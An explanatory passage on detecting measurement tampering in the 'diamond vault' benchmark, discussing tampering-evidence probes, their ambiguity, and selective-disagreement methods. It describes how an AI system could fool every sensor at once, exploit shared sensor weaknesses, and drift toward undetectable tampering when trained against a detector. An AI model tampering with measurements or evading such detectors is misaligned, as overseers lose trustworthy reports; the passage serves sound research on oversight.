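Suppose the vault's camera and scale always agree unless someone has interfered. If the camera shows a diamond and the scale shows nothing, at least one of them is wrong. The designer can tell this without opening the vault, but can't tell whether the diamond is still there. Disagreement therefore identifies some states in which a measurement is false, which provides partial overlap without ground truth. The sensors don't have to be separate devices. Roger and colleagues point out that a single video can contain enough detail to reveal inconsistencies in a poor forgery.

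The tampering-evidence probe uses these cases as its examples of tampering. It trains on trusted examples, which have no tampering and no disagreement, and on untrusted examples, which have both. "Someone has tampered with a sensor" and "the sensors disagree" therefore both fit every training example. They differ only when tampering fools every sensor, and no training example is labelled as a case of that. The two-hypothesis proof applies, so the probe's score of 0.93 on fake positives depends on how the network represents tampering. In the diamond data, the network apparently represents complete tampering enough like partial tampering for the probe to detect it. If the network represented it like an ordinary quiet night, the same training would produce a probe that missed it.

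Skilled tampering also leaves fewer examples to learn from. Suppose an attempt to fool three sensors succeeds on each one independently:

| Chance of fooling each sensor | Sensors disagree | All three fooled |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 27% | 73% |
| 99% | 3% | 97% |

If the sensors share a weakness, so that any action fools either all of them or none, they never disagree. Adding a fourth sensor with the same weakness would not produce any disagreement.

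Training against a detector would push a system in the same direction. Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into fixed data sets, so no system in their experiments was trying to avoid detection. They expect that a system trained to get good measurements would produce little data with visible inconsistencies. They suggest having people create examples of partial tampering, or training a separate system in a safer environment with weaker penalties for inconsistency.

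Some of Roger and colleagues' other tests are more encouraging. They left a quarter of the more complicated actions out of the diamond training data, and the detectors did about as well on programs that used those actions. This shows some transfer to kinds of tampering that training did not cover, which is relevant to hybrid goals. But the researchers built all the programs by inserting actions into the same master template, and the detectors worked almost as well after the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters. They take this as a hint that the models rely mostly on patterns in the data and not on knowledge of the programming language. Such patterns might not exist outside the benchmark.

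The evaluation on the diamond data also has a gap in overlap. Its real positives exclude programs in which the diamond is safe but at least one measurement would have been positive even without the diamond. Among the scored examples, the diamond is therefore safe exactly when no tampering has occurred, so a detector of diamonds and a detector of tampering would both score perfectly. Roger and colleagues accept this because either detector could remove the incentive to tamper. However, a score of 0.93 is then not evidence that the probe tracks the diamond.

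### Finding where the hypotheses disagree

Image classifiers can face the same ambiguity. If every water bird in the training images appears against water, a classifier can reach zero error on those images using only the background. Lee et al., in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train a set of classifiers that all fit the labelled images but make different predictions on new, unlabelled ones. They then choose among them using extra information, such as a few labels for the new images. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, apply selective disagreement to the measurement tampering benchmarks.

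In the vault example, suppose the unlabelled data are records of a thousand nights, ten of which involve a theft with a false picture. A predictor of the diamond and a predictor of the picture agree on the other 990 nights. If training finds both predictors, the designer can send a guard to check one of the ten nights where they differ, and a reliable answer shows which predictor is tracking the diamond. If the guard checked nights at random, finding the first such theft would take about 91 visits on average. The method needs unlabelled examples from D, and the guard must still be able to find out what happened on the chosen night.
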